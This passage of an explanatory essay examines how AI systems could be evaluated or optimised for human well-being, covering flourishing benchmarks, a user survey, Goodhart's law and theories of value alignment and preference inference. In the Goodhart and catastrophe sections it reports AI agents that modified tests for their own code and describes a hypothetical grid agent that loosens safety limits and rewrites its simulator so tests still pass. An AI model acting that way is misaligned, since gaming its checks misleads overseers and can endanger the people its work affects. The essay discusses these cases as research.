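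Averages are a poor tool for this in any case. In research published before the August statement, OpenAI found that even among heavy users of its voice mode, only a small group had many emotionally expressive conversations. It warned that platform-wide averages might not reveal any effect on that group. For the same project, MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. That is much closer to what a well-being objective would need. But as Ruan and colleagues point out, every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it could compare different ways of using one but couldn't compare use with non-use.

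### One set of questions, two rubrics

The Flourishing AI Benchmark instead ignores users' reactions and grades a chatbot's answers against a list of goods. Its first version, published in July 2025, took the six areas of VanderWeele's flourishing index and added a seventh, faith and spirituality. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues then built a Christian version, described in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026). Most of the team works for Gloo, an American company that provides technology to churches.

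Both versions now use the same 807 questions, which the team cut from 1,229 after experts in theology, psychology, ethics and other fields reviewed them. About 43 per cent have a factually correct answer. The rest ask for guidance, for example on how to forgive a close friend. The chatbot answers each question once, with no follow-up. A language model then grades the answer while playing an expert in each of the seven areas. In the Christian version these experts are Christians, and their rubric rewards answers that fit or draw on a Christian account of the subject.

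The judges also grade an answer on areas that the question did not mention. Advice about a household budget can therefore score higher if it mentions generosity or, in the Christian version, stewardship of what God has provided. A geometric mean combines the scores, so strength on one criterion cannot fully make up for weakness on another. Scores of 90 and 40 have a geometric mean of 60, compared with an ordinary average of 65. Skytland and colleagues give a theological reason for this choice, saying that flourishing requires coherence across the whole of life.

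They tested 20 models in December 2025. The average was 78 out of 100 under the general rubric and 61 under the Christian one, and every model scored lower under the second. The order changed too, as these eight models show:

| Model | General rubric | Place | Christian rubric | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 85 | 1= | 63 | 8= |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 84 | 3= | 67 | 4= |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 84 | 3= | 68 | 2= |
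| Qwen3 235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 83 | 6= | 70 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 81 | 9 | 60 | 15= |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 80 | 10 | 66 | 6= |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 79 | 11= | 60 | 15= |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 51 | 20 | 41 | 20 |

A church would pick Grok if it chose a chatbot by the general score, and Qwen if it chose by the Christian score. The weakest models came last on both, presumably because their answers were poor by most standards.

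The average fell furthest on faith, from 79 to 48, and least on health, from 80 to 75. Happiness fell by 21 points, meaning by 19, finances by 16, relationships by 11 and character by 10. This fits the theories of well-being, which mostly agree that physical pain is bad but differ over what life is for.

In the paper's example about forgiveness, a typical reply calls forgiveness a tool for one's own healing and suggests keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and allowing time. This reply scores well under the general rubric but low under the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping and leaves out Scripture and reconciliation. The reply that scores higher under the Christian rubric gives similar practical advice, including that forgiving does not require immediate reconciliation, but grounds it in God's grace and suggests prayer and talking to a pastor.

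Skytland and colleagues conclude that chatbots are not neutral and by default follow a "Procedural Secularism" that favours individual autonomy and the language of therapy and avoids commitments about God. They are right that the typical reply takes a position, since telling someone to forgive for the sake of her own healing assumes something about why forgiveness matters. For the same reason, the general score of 78 is no more neutral than the score of 61.

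The size of the fall is harder to interpret. A rubric based on any one tradition's ideas will give lower scores to answers that weren't written to express them. If Buddhist and Islamic rubrics also lowered the average by about 17 points, the fall would mainly reflect how specific the rubrics are. Researchers would need to test such rubrics before concluding that the models are further from Christianity than from other faiths.

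Scores depend on the choice of questions as well as the rubric. In the 2025 version, which had a longer list of questions and tested 28 models, relationships was among the areas where models did worst. In the revised general version, it has the highest average, at 84. Newer models may explain some of this change, but the team also rewrote and rebalanced the questions.

A language model also did the grading, and it may share the habits of the models it grades. Skytland and colleagues reply that they gave the judges strict instructions, kept conditions the same for every model and found similar patterns across several judge personas. These steps help with consistency, but the personas are not independent judges, and their grades could still be consistently wrong about what a thoughtful Christian would think of an answer. It is also unclear whether a two-point gap, such as Qwen's lead over GPT-OSS,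 is meaningful.

Single replies don't show what a chatbot would do once it knew more about the person. By the paper's own account, models can write from within the faith when asked, so the benchmark tests what they tell a stranger, who could be a Baptist, a Muslim or an atheist. A low score on faith cannot settle whether a chatbot should, by default, offer Scripture to someone who has not mentioned religion.

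Skytland and colleagues worry more broadly that chatbots gradually teach users what to value, which they compare to religious instruction. That could be happening, but, as they acknowledge, the benchmark does not measure any effect on users. A user might forgive her friend even after reading the secular advice, or ignore the Christian advice.

### Asking users about their lives

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users, and in September it surveyed 624 of them again. It published the results that December as *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). Its researchers chose four measures: satisfaction with life, confidence in one's capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. They combined the survey with interviews that an AI conducted and with records of how people had used their accounts.

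The last three measures resemble the basic psychological needs in self-determination theory: competence, autonomy and relatedness. The match is loosest for autonomy. People who scored high on self-knowledge said they knew what they believed and why, and relied on their own judgement. Someone could say this and still have very little control over her life. The four measures also leave out physical health and money, which VanderWeele's index includes.

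About 70 per cent of the people in the first survey said their lives were going well or very well, which is close to the figures for the general public. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the time people spent with Claude and the number of conversations they had were almost unrelated to any of the four measures. Whether people used AI deliberately or out of habit mattered more.

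虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the study, reports correlations between this "intentional" use and self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capabilities (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Squaring these correlations shows that intentional use is associated with about 13 per cent of the variation between people in self-knowledge, but only 3 per cent in life satisfaction. The correlations with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened when the researchers adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything. Age may explain part of the remaining association, because older users reported both more intentional use and higher well-being.

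Over the six months, only capabilities changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The fall was 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. It was smaller in each older group and could have been due to chance from the age of 35, as Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) notes. A quarter of the youngest group told the interviewer that at least one of their skills had got worse, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 45 and over. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. Many young people also start a course or a job in September.

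The interviews show a problem with the measure of capabilities. According to 虎嗅网, 80 per cent of the 535 people who talked about their skills had improved one or learned a new one, but 69 per cent of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI. People who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt that they had lost one, did not rate their overall capabilities significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. Someone applying Sen's capability approach would ask what they could still do if they could no longer afford the subscription.

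Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists the limits that the researchers acknowledge in their study. It had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy and paying users were over-represented. The company wrote the questions and had not validated them. Only 28 per cent answered the second survey, and those who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, so the people it suited least may be missing from the follow-up. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the work.

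Because the study only observed people, it cannot show whether deliberate use makes them feel better, whether people who are doing well find it easier to use AI deliberately, or whether something else causes both. The finding that hours of use hardly matter is convenient for Anthropic, which sells usage. That doesn't make it false, and the company did publish the less flattering result about young adults. Anthropic is now testing whether a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want it to behave makes their use more deliberate. This treats deliberate use as a goal, though no one has yet shown that increasing it improves well-being.

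### Who chose the dimensions

Staff at Anthropic chose its four measures, and a company that serves churches chose which account of flourishing its Christian benchmark would use. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to involve more people in such choices with their *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The team, based mainly at the MIT Media Lab and other American universities, published it in October 2026. It contains 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and sorts them into psychological, physical and social effects. Some metrics come from existing benchmarks and others from experts, and anyone with relevant expertise can submit more without knowing how to program.

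Each metric describes a behaviour that a chatbot should show or avoid. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, and another model judges the transcript. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten chatbots tested showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of the tests for that. Human experts checked some of the verdicts, and a majority of them agreed with the judge model in 83.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

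ImpactBench has an advantage over the Flourishing AI Benchmark because it tests longer conversations instead of single replies, and flattery and dependence can build up over several turns. But its users are simulated, so the 53.1 per cent describes how chatbots behave, not what happens to people. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the temptations in one set of tests may be stronger.

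Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide what counts as good behaviour. They ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, and they note that one group may reject another group's criteria. Some of their own judgements are debatable. For example, ImpactBench counts it as harmful to complete a student's task without teaching her anything, which suits an essay she is supposed to learn from but applies less well to a bibliography she needs formatted by midnight.

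An open call for metrics also requires someone to decide which ones to accept. Each submission needs a justification from research or established expert knowledge, and the team then validates the submission and turns it into a test. This keeps out arbitrary demands but favours values that researchers have already studied. A psychologist who thinks chatbots should encourage people to see their friends can cite trials on loneliness. A congregation that thinks they should encourage prayer could cite evidence that prayer reduces anxiety, but that is not why its members pray. To submit their actual reason, they would have to persuade the team that theology counts as expert knowledge.

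## The problem of specifying values for an optimiser

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener described what can go wrong when people give a machine an objective that only resembles what they want. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles pile up, and the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

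Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before it finishes, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An off switch is not enough, because someone has to notice the problem in time to use it. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users noticed the flattery. A system that chose programmes for small children by a slightly wrong measure of well-being might run for twenty years before anyone saw the effects.

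### Goodhart's law

Using a measure as a target can make it a worse measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

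*Regressional Goodhart* occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Suppose a city tries 50 programmes and picks the one with the largest measured rise in life satisfaction. The winner was probably good, but probably also lucky. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of results (and both follow bell curves), a winner that scored 0.4 points above the average has an expected true advantage of only 0.2 points. The city should still pick it, but expect a smaller benefit than it measured. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four to overcome, since ordinary statistics can correct for it.

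*Extremal Goodhart* is harder to foresee. It occurs when optimisation pushes people outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Adults who sleep eight hours a night may well feel better than those who sleep five, but a system that maximised hours of sleep would sedate people for most of the day.

In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. If happy people volunteer more because they have more energy, making unhappy people volunteer will not make them happier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot then produces longer answers that are no better.

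In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone games the proxy. A care home whose funding depends on its residents' life satisfaction can coach them to answer "10", or admit only cheerful people. An AI can also game its own objective. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to do so, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of AI agents that modified the tests for their own code to get better results.

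Pushing a proxy too far sometimes just wastes effort and sometimes does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law, and prove that the difference depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. Suppose a system searches 100,000 policies. If the proxy is never wrong by more than one point, the policy with the top score is at most two points worse than the best one. But if the proxy overrates a single terrible policy by 1,000 points, a thorough search will choose that policy.

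### Leaving out something people value

An objective can measure everything it includes perfectly and still omit something important. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of the features, and it keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible. Each feature has a minimum value.

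They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective will be at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the machine could raise its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase something in the objective, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. A further theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can exceed any limit. The first is that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each good matters less the more of it people have. The second is that at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor.

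Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair they could have chosen.

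Suppose a woman spends a share *a* of her free time on extra paid work and the remaining share *b* with her friends, so *a* + *b* = 1. Her well-being is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. A system that treats productive citizenship as well-being counts only *a*.

| Share for work (*a*, the proxy) | Share for friends (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
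| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If she starts at *a* = 0.2, the system improves her well-being until *a* reaches 0.5. Her well-being then falls, and beyond 0.8 she is worse off than when the system started. Nearly a quarter of the total fall from the peak occurs when she gives up the last hundredth of her time, which was her only remaining contact with friends. The proxy rises steadily throughout, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

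Time with friends, the omitted good, falls to zero, as the first theorem predicts. Because it cannot go any lower, her well-being never drops below 1.00. With logarithms instead of square roots, her well-being would fall without limit as *b* approached zero. That would better describe something people cannot live without, such as water.

### When limited optimisation helps

Optimising a proxy a little can help or hurt, depending on the starting point. For the woman at *a* = 0.2, an extra minute of work adds twice as much to her well-being as an extra minute with friends, so a system that counts only work helps her at first. If she had started at 0.5, every shift towards work would have hurt her.

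Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a general result. Small steps are sure to help if the objective includes the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and if the machine sacrifices the omitted features only as much as it needs to. People must then revise the objective as their priorities change, and the machine must change the world slowly enough for them to react, which was also Wiener's concern. This condition is hard for feeds to meet, because they adjust far faster than anyone can measure well-being.

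Another safeguard is to hold everything outside the objective constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the woman's case, the system could then raise *a* only by finding her more time, for example by shortening her commute. But the designers would need to know what to hold constant, and if they had a full list of what people value, they could have put it in the objective.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They compare a system with a harmless default, such as an untrained program that acts more or less at random and achieves little. With even a little information about what people want, the system can improve on the default, provided it does not stray too far. The proof shows that a suitable objective and amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them. Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they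 penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original model or stop its training early.

The same paper argues that very capable systems will cause catastrophes if they pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. In its example, an AI agent manages the software of an electricity grid, and its objective is to minimise power cuts and pass simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid these tricks, but there are too many others to list in advance.

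According to the theorem behind the argument, a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the average chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* compares the lowest acceptable result with what a powerful system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective, and it grows as the latter approaches zero. If the two figures are 0.5 and 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or as many yes-or-no answers, which is a huge number for a survey but a modest amount of data for a large feed.

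These numbers illustrate how much depends on *D*, but they are invented and the formula gives only a minimum, so they do not show that a safe objective is within reach. When Marklund and colleagues call the amount of information prohibitive, they assume that describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although someone who hates one blackout will hate most others. A second version allows for groups of similar outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. The paper gives good reasons to distrust unlimited optimisation but does not establish that real objectives meet its conditions.

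### Six targets for alignment

Optimising a proxy with restraint still leaves open what the proxy should stand for. AI researchers call the task of giving a system the right goals "alignment". *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in listing six things a system could align with. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant, "Get me out of debt as fast as you can."

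| Target | What the assistant does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sells the car she needs to get to work | It takes her words too literally |
| Intentions | Finds her a cheaper loan and leaves the car alone | She may intend something foolish or wrong, such as using her mother's savings without asking |
| Revealed preferences | Notes that she buys lottery tickets every day, and buys her more | Choices also reflect addiction, ignorance and low expectations |
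| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well | Nobody can observe these preferences, and a well-informed person can still want to cheat her mother |
| Interests | Does what is best for her, perhaps by blocking the lottery website | What is best for her may be unfair to other people |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do | People disagree about morality and about who should define it |

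The targets in the table overlap. To understand "as fast as you can", the assistant already has to know that she values her job. But further down the table, it relies less on what she says and does, and more on a standard that somebody else supplies. It can interpret her instructions with a dictionary and some common sense, but it can't identify her interests without one of the disputed theories of well-being.

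Gabriel thinks principles should combine these targets. For example, the assistant could follow the woman's wishes unless this would harm someone else. That rule protects her mother's savings, but it leaves unclear whether worrying her mother counts as harm. He also thinks it matters more to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can fairly accept than to find the true morality.

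### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

The woman's debts are mostly her own business, but feeds and public services affect many people who do not operate them. Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

In one example, a man named Mark builds a feed that maximises engagement and finds that it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care and carries on, the system is directly aligned with him and only social alignment has failed. The feed and its effects are the same in both cases. Better engineering would help in the first case, but in the second Mark already has the feed he wants, so changing it would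 take laws, social norms or pressure from customers.

A ministry that wanted only lower unemployment figures could likewise get a system that was directly aligned with it and failed the jobseekers.

Social alignment requires a system to weigh costs and benefits as society would, which can mean accepting some costs to others. This is difficult when society disagrees. Korinek and Balwit point out that even an operator who cares about everyone equally becomes a dictator as soon as his idea of what society wants differs from what it actually wants. They would rather rely on rankings that nearly everyone accepts, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. A system that acts against one of these rankings violates social alignment.

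This sets useful limits but leaves many choices open. In the hypothetical city that could fund job placement, pain clinics or neighbourhood groups, nearly everyone might agree that any of the three was better than nothing but disagree about which was best. Social alignment in this sense permits all three, so the operator decides which to fund.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give a powerful machine a fixed objective. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues studied one advantage of this uncertainty in a simple game where a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide.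 If the robot is unsure whether the action is good, it has a reason to let the person decide.

Suppose a system could move an old man into sheltered housing. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would improve his life by 5 points and a 40 per cent chance that it would make his life 6 points worse. Moving him without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 points. If the system asks and he knows what is good for him, he accepts in the first case and refuses in the second. Asking then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the system asks.

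The advantage of asking shrinks if people make mistakes and the system grows more confident. With the original estimates, asking the man is better as long as he is wrong less than 44 per cent of the time. Once the system is 95 per cent sure that the move would help, asking is better only if he is wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time. A confident system that expects people to misjudge their own good will stop asking them. If its confidence comes from a wrong model of the man, his refusal may not change its decision.

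The uncertainty is an improvement on Wiener's bottle factory, because an uncertain system would have consulted the factory's owner before making the bottles. But the designer still decides which behaviour counts as evidence of preferences and how often the model assumes that people make mistakes. The designer also decides whose preferences count, how to weigh them against each other, and whether satisfying preferences is the right aim.

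### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the more ambitious proposal that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in Korinek and Balwit) and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree.

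This approach applies the target of informed preferences to all of humanity. It is attractive because it avoids making today's mistakes permanent. An AI that served people's actual wishes in 1700 would have helped slave traders, whereas one that worked out what people would want after learning and thinking more might have refused.

But the result depends heavily on how the AI extrapolates. Suppose a woman wishes she were more devout, while her brother wishes he could shake off his religious upbringing. If the AI models each as the person they wish to be, those two models will disagree more than the siblings do now. The order of learning could also matter, since someone who reads Bentham before Aristotle may reach different conclusions from someone who reads them in reverse. Nobody can check the answer, because the wiser people whose wishes it describes do not exist. If real people object,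 the AI can attribute their objection to the ignorance it was supposed to correct.

The designer therefore has to choose who belongs to "we", which improvements to make to people's knowledge and character, and how much agreement is enough to act on. If the extrapolated wishes never converge, someone must also decide what the AI should do instead.

### Norms for a social role

Russell and Yudkowsky both start from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong foundation. People often construct their preferences from reasons and values, some of which may have no common scale. A woman who has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father may have no fixed way of weighing one against the other for a system to discover. Theories of rational choice also do not determine which preferences are morally acceptable.

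Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI should instead meet the standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A tutor and a general-purpose assistant would then follow different standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for learning from rewards in narrow tasks, where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

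An AI employment adviser, for example, could tell the truth about vacancies, respect the client's wishes where possible and keep her secrets without assigning a number to her well-being. Norms like these may also avoid some of the dangers of strong optimisation. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers objectives that score outcomes, which they contrast with objectives that score actions directly. A system that only has to be honest itself is not trying to maximise honesty in the world.

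Established roles can have bad norms, though. In the 1950s, American doctors commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients and considered this good practice. New roles may have no settled norms. A chatbot can be both a boy's maths tutor and the only one he confides in, and the standards for good tutoring don't cover when to tell someone else that he is in trouble.

Designers also have to build a good norm into the system. Austrian law required the employment service to respect people's wishes as far as possible, but the service's algorithm predicted days in work. Whoever designs an AI for a role has to decide where the role ends, who takes part in the negotiation, and which norm takes priority when two conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a review and a research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one claim. Their idea seems strongest for narrow jobs with long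 traditions.

### Positive alignment

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should do more than avoid harm. A chatbot can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users. The paper compares alignment research with psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century studying mental illness before it turned to what makes people thrive. It defines positive alignment as developing systems that remain safe and actively support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that respect different values and leave users in charge of their own lives.

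Laukkonen and colleagues picture the possible behaviour of an AI as a landscape. Safety rules are mountains that keep it out of dangerous valleys, but between them lies a wide plain where it is neither dangerous nor very helpful. Positive alignment would add good valleys for it to settle in. They suggest that these valleys might also keep it away from flattery and similar faults, so that developers would not have to ban each one separately. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison with psychology provides little evidence for it.

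They also argue that safety rules already contain unacknowledged values. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb may readily help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. This is a fair point against developers who regard harm prevention as neutral.

However, requiring a system only to avoid certain harms has an advantage, because the system is then not maximising any measure of well-being. Once developers train it to raise a flourishing score, whatever the score omits is at risk, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise. They also decline to choose between the main theories of well-being, because virtues, achievements, satisfied desires and happiness tend to support one another. But a powerful system can produce one of these goods without the others, as in the earlier example of the drug and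 the friend, and it then needs a ranking of them.

Developers would also have to write down a definition of flourishing, because Laukkonen and colleagues want such definitions built into the tests that AI models must pass. Their choice can change which model does best, as it did between the two rubrics of the Flourishing AI Benchmark.

To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from goals that others impose. One user could ask her assistant to remind her to ring her brother whenever she has scrolled for an hour, and another could ask for a system that just follows instructions. This lets the user decide more than coherent extrapolated volition does, and it works well for people who know what they want and say so.

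The developer still chooses the training data, the options on offer and the values of the basic model. Laukkonen and colleagues hope these values will be as universal as possible. They say the question of who should specify them has been neglected, and name developers, companies that deploy the models, institutions, users and communities as candidates. Until someone settles it, a person who never opens the settings will get the developer's default idea of flourishing.

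## Learning what people want from their behaviour, and changing it in the process

A developer who doesn't want to impose a default can try to infer each user's preferences from her behaviour. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. Feeds rely on revealed preferences when they treat clicks as wants, and Russell's uncertain machines would also learn from what people do.

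Suppose a man eats a bag of crisps every night. He may be happy with the habit, or he may want to stop and keep failing. An assistant that orders his groceries should keep buying crisps in the first case and perhaps not in the second, but it can't tell which case applies from his behaviour alone, because he eats the crisps in both.

### Why behaviour fits more than one set of wants

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Its most common model of choice allows for mistakes, but only random ones. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the model makes the probability of each choice proportional to exp(*β* × *U*), where *U* is the expected utility of the choice and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When *β* is 0, the person chooses at random, and when *β* is large, they almost always choose the option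 with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the man eats crisps on 27 nights out of 30, or odds of 9 to 1. Then *β* times the difference in utility must equal the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If *β* is 1, crisps are worth 2.2 units more to him than going without, and if *β* is 2, they are worth 1.1 units more. Because no positive *β* makes crisps the worse option, the model can treat only the three nights without them as mistakes. A habit he regrets therefore counts as strong evidence that he wants the crisps.

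A better model would include weakness of will. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that once a system allows for unknown kinds of irrationality, behaviour alone no longer reveals what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores how much he wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all his biases. The system observes only the behaviour and has to work out both. At least four combinations fit the man with the crisps:

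| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| To eat crisps at eleven | He does what he wants |
| To stop eating them | He gives in to temptation late at night |
| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants |
| To avoid everything he in fact does | He always does the opposite of what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given some planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Longer observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. A system that guesses what the person wants and acts on that guess cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

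### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Two silly explanations come close to this minimum because each adds only a few words to that description. One is that the man would act the same way whatever he wanted, and the other is that he wants to do exactly what he does.

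A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple. Suppose the man values his health but gives in at night. An account that reverses both everything he wants and the way he turns wants into actions predicts the same behaviour, and is only about two minus signs longer. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. People from different cultures would fill in these details differently. They offer this argument as a conjecture, and the problem of reversed values does not depend on it. Both arguments assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, which seems reasonable.

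Nobody believes that the man hates everything he pursues. People judge one another's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and that designers will have to build such "normative assumptions" into AI systems. One might be that what a person says calmly the next morning is better evidence of what he wants than what he does at eleven at night. Asking the man what he wants still requires such an assumption, because speaking is also behaviour, and his wife's presence might be the only reason he says he wants to stop.

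A system that starts with a few good assumptions might learn the rest from data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two ways to supply those assumptions. Designers can list the known biases, but they will miss any that psychologists have not discovered. They can instead let the system learn people's biases along with their preferences, but then they have to limit which biases it considers. Otherwise, it could again conclude that people want the opposite of what they do.

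### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves them, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user of an online platform as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts to what is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self doesn't like an item. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

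Suppose a woman watches short videos. Each is worth 2 points to her reflective self until she has had enough, and any other use of the time is worth 1 point. She wants ten videos on average, which gives her a net benefit of 10 points. But if each video has a chance *p* of getting her impulsive self to watch another, she will watch an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more after she has had enough. For each extra video, she loses the point she could have gained elsewhere.

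| Chance that a video hooks her (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

As the videos become more compulsive, her viewing doubles while her benefit falls to nothing, and then she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform changes only how compulsive its content is, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform had instead made the videos interesting enough that she wanted 20 of them, she would also have watched 20, but her benefit would have been 20. Her visits would be equally long in both cases, so the platform can't use their length to tell the cases apart.

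The model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so profit plays no part in this result. Not every appeal to impulse is harmful. If the more compulsive videos are also better, the user's benefit can rise at first and fall only later. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine behavioural models with small amounts of other data to find out which kind of content they have.

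The reflective self can be mistaken too. A student who thinks every minute away from her books is wasted may be better off for an hour of silly videos, even though she regrets it. The model counts that hour as a loss because it assumes the reflective self is right, and more data about her viewing would not correct this.

### The search for true preferences

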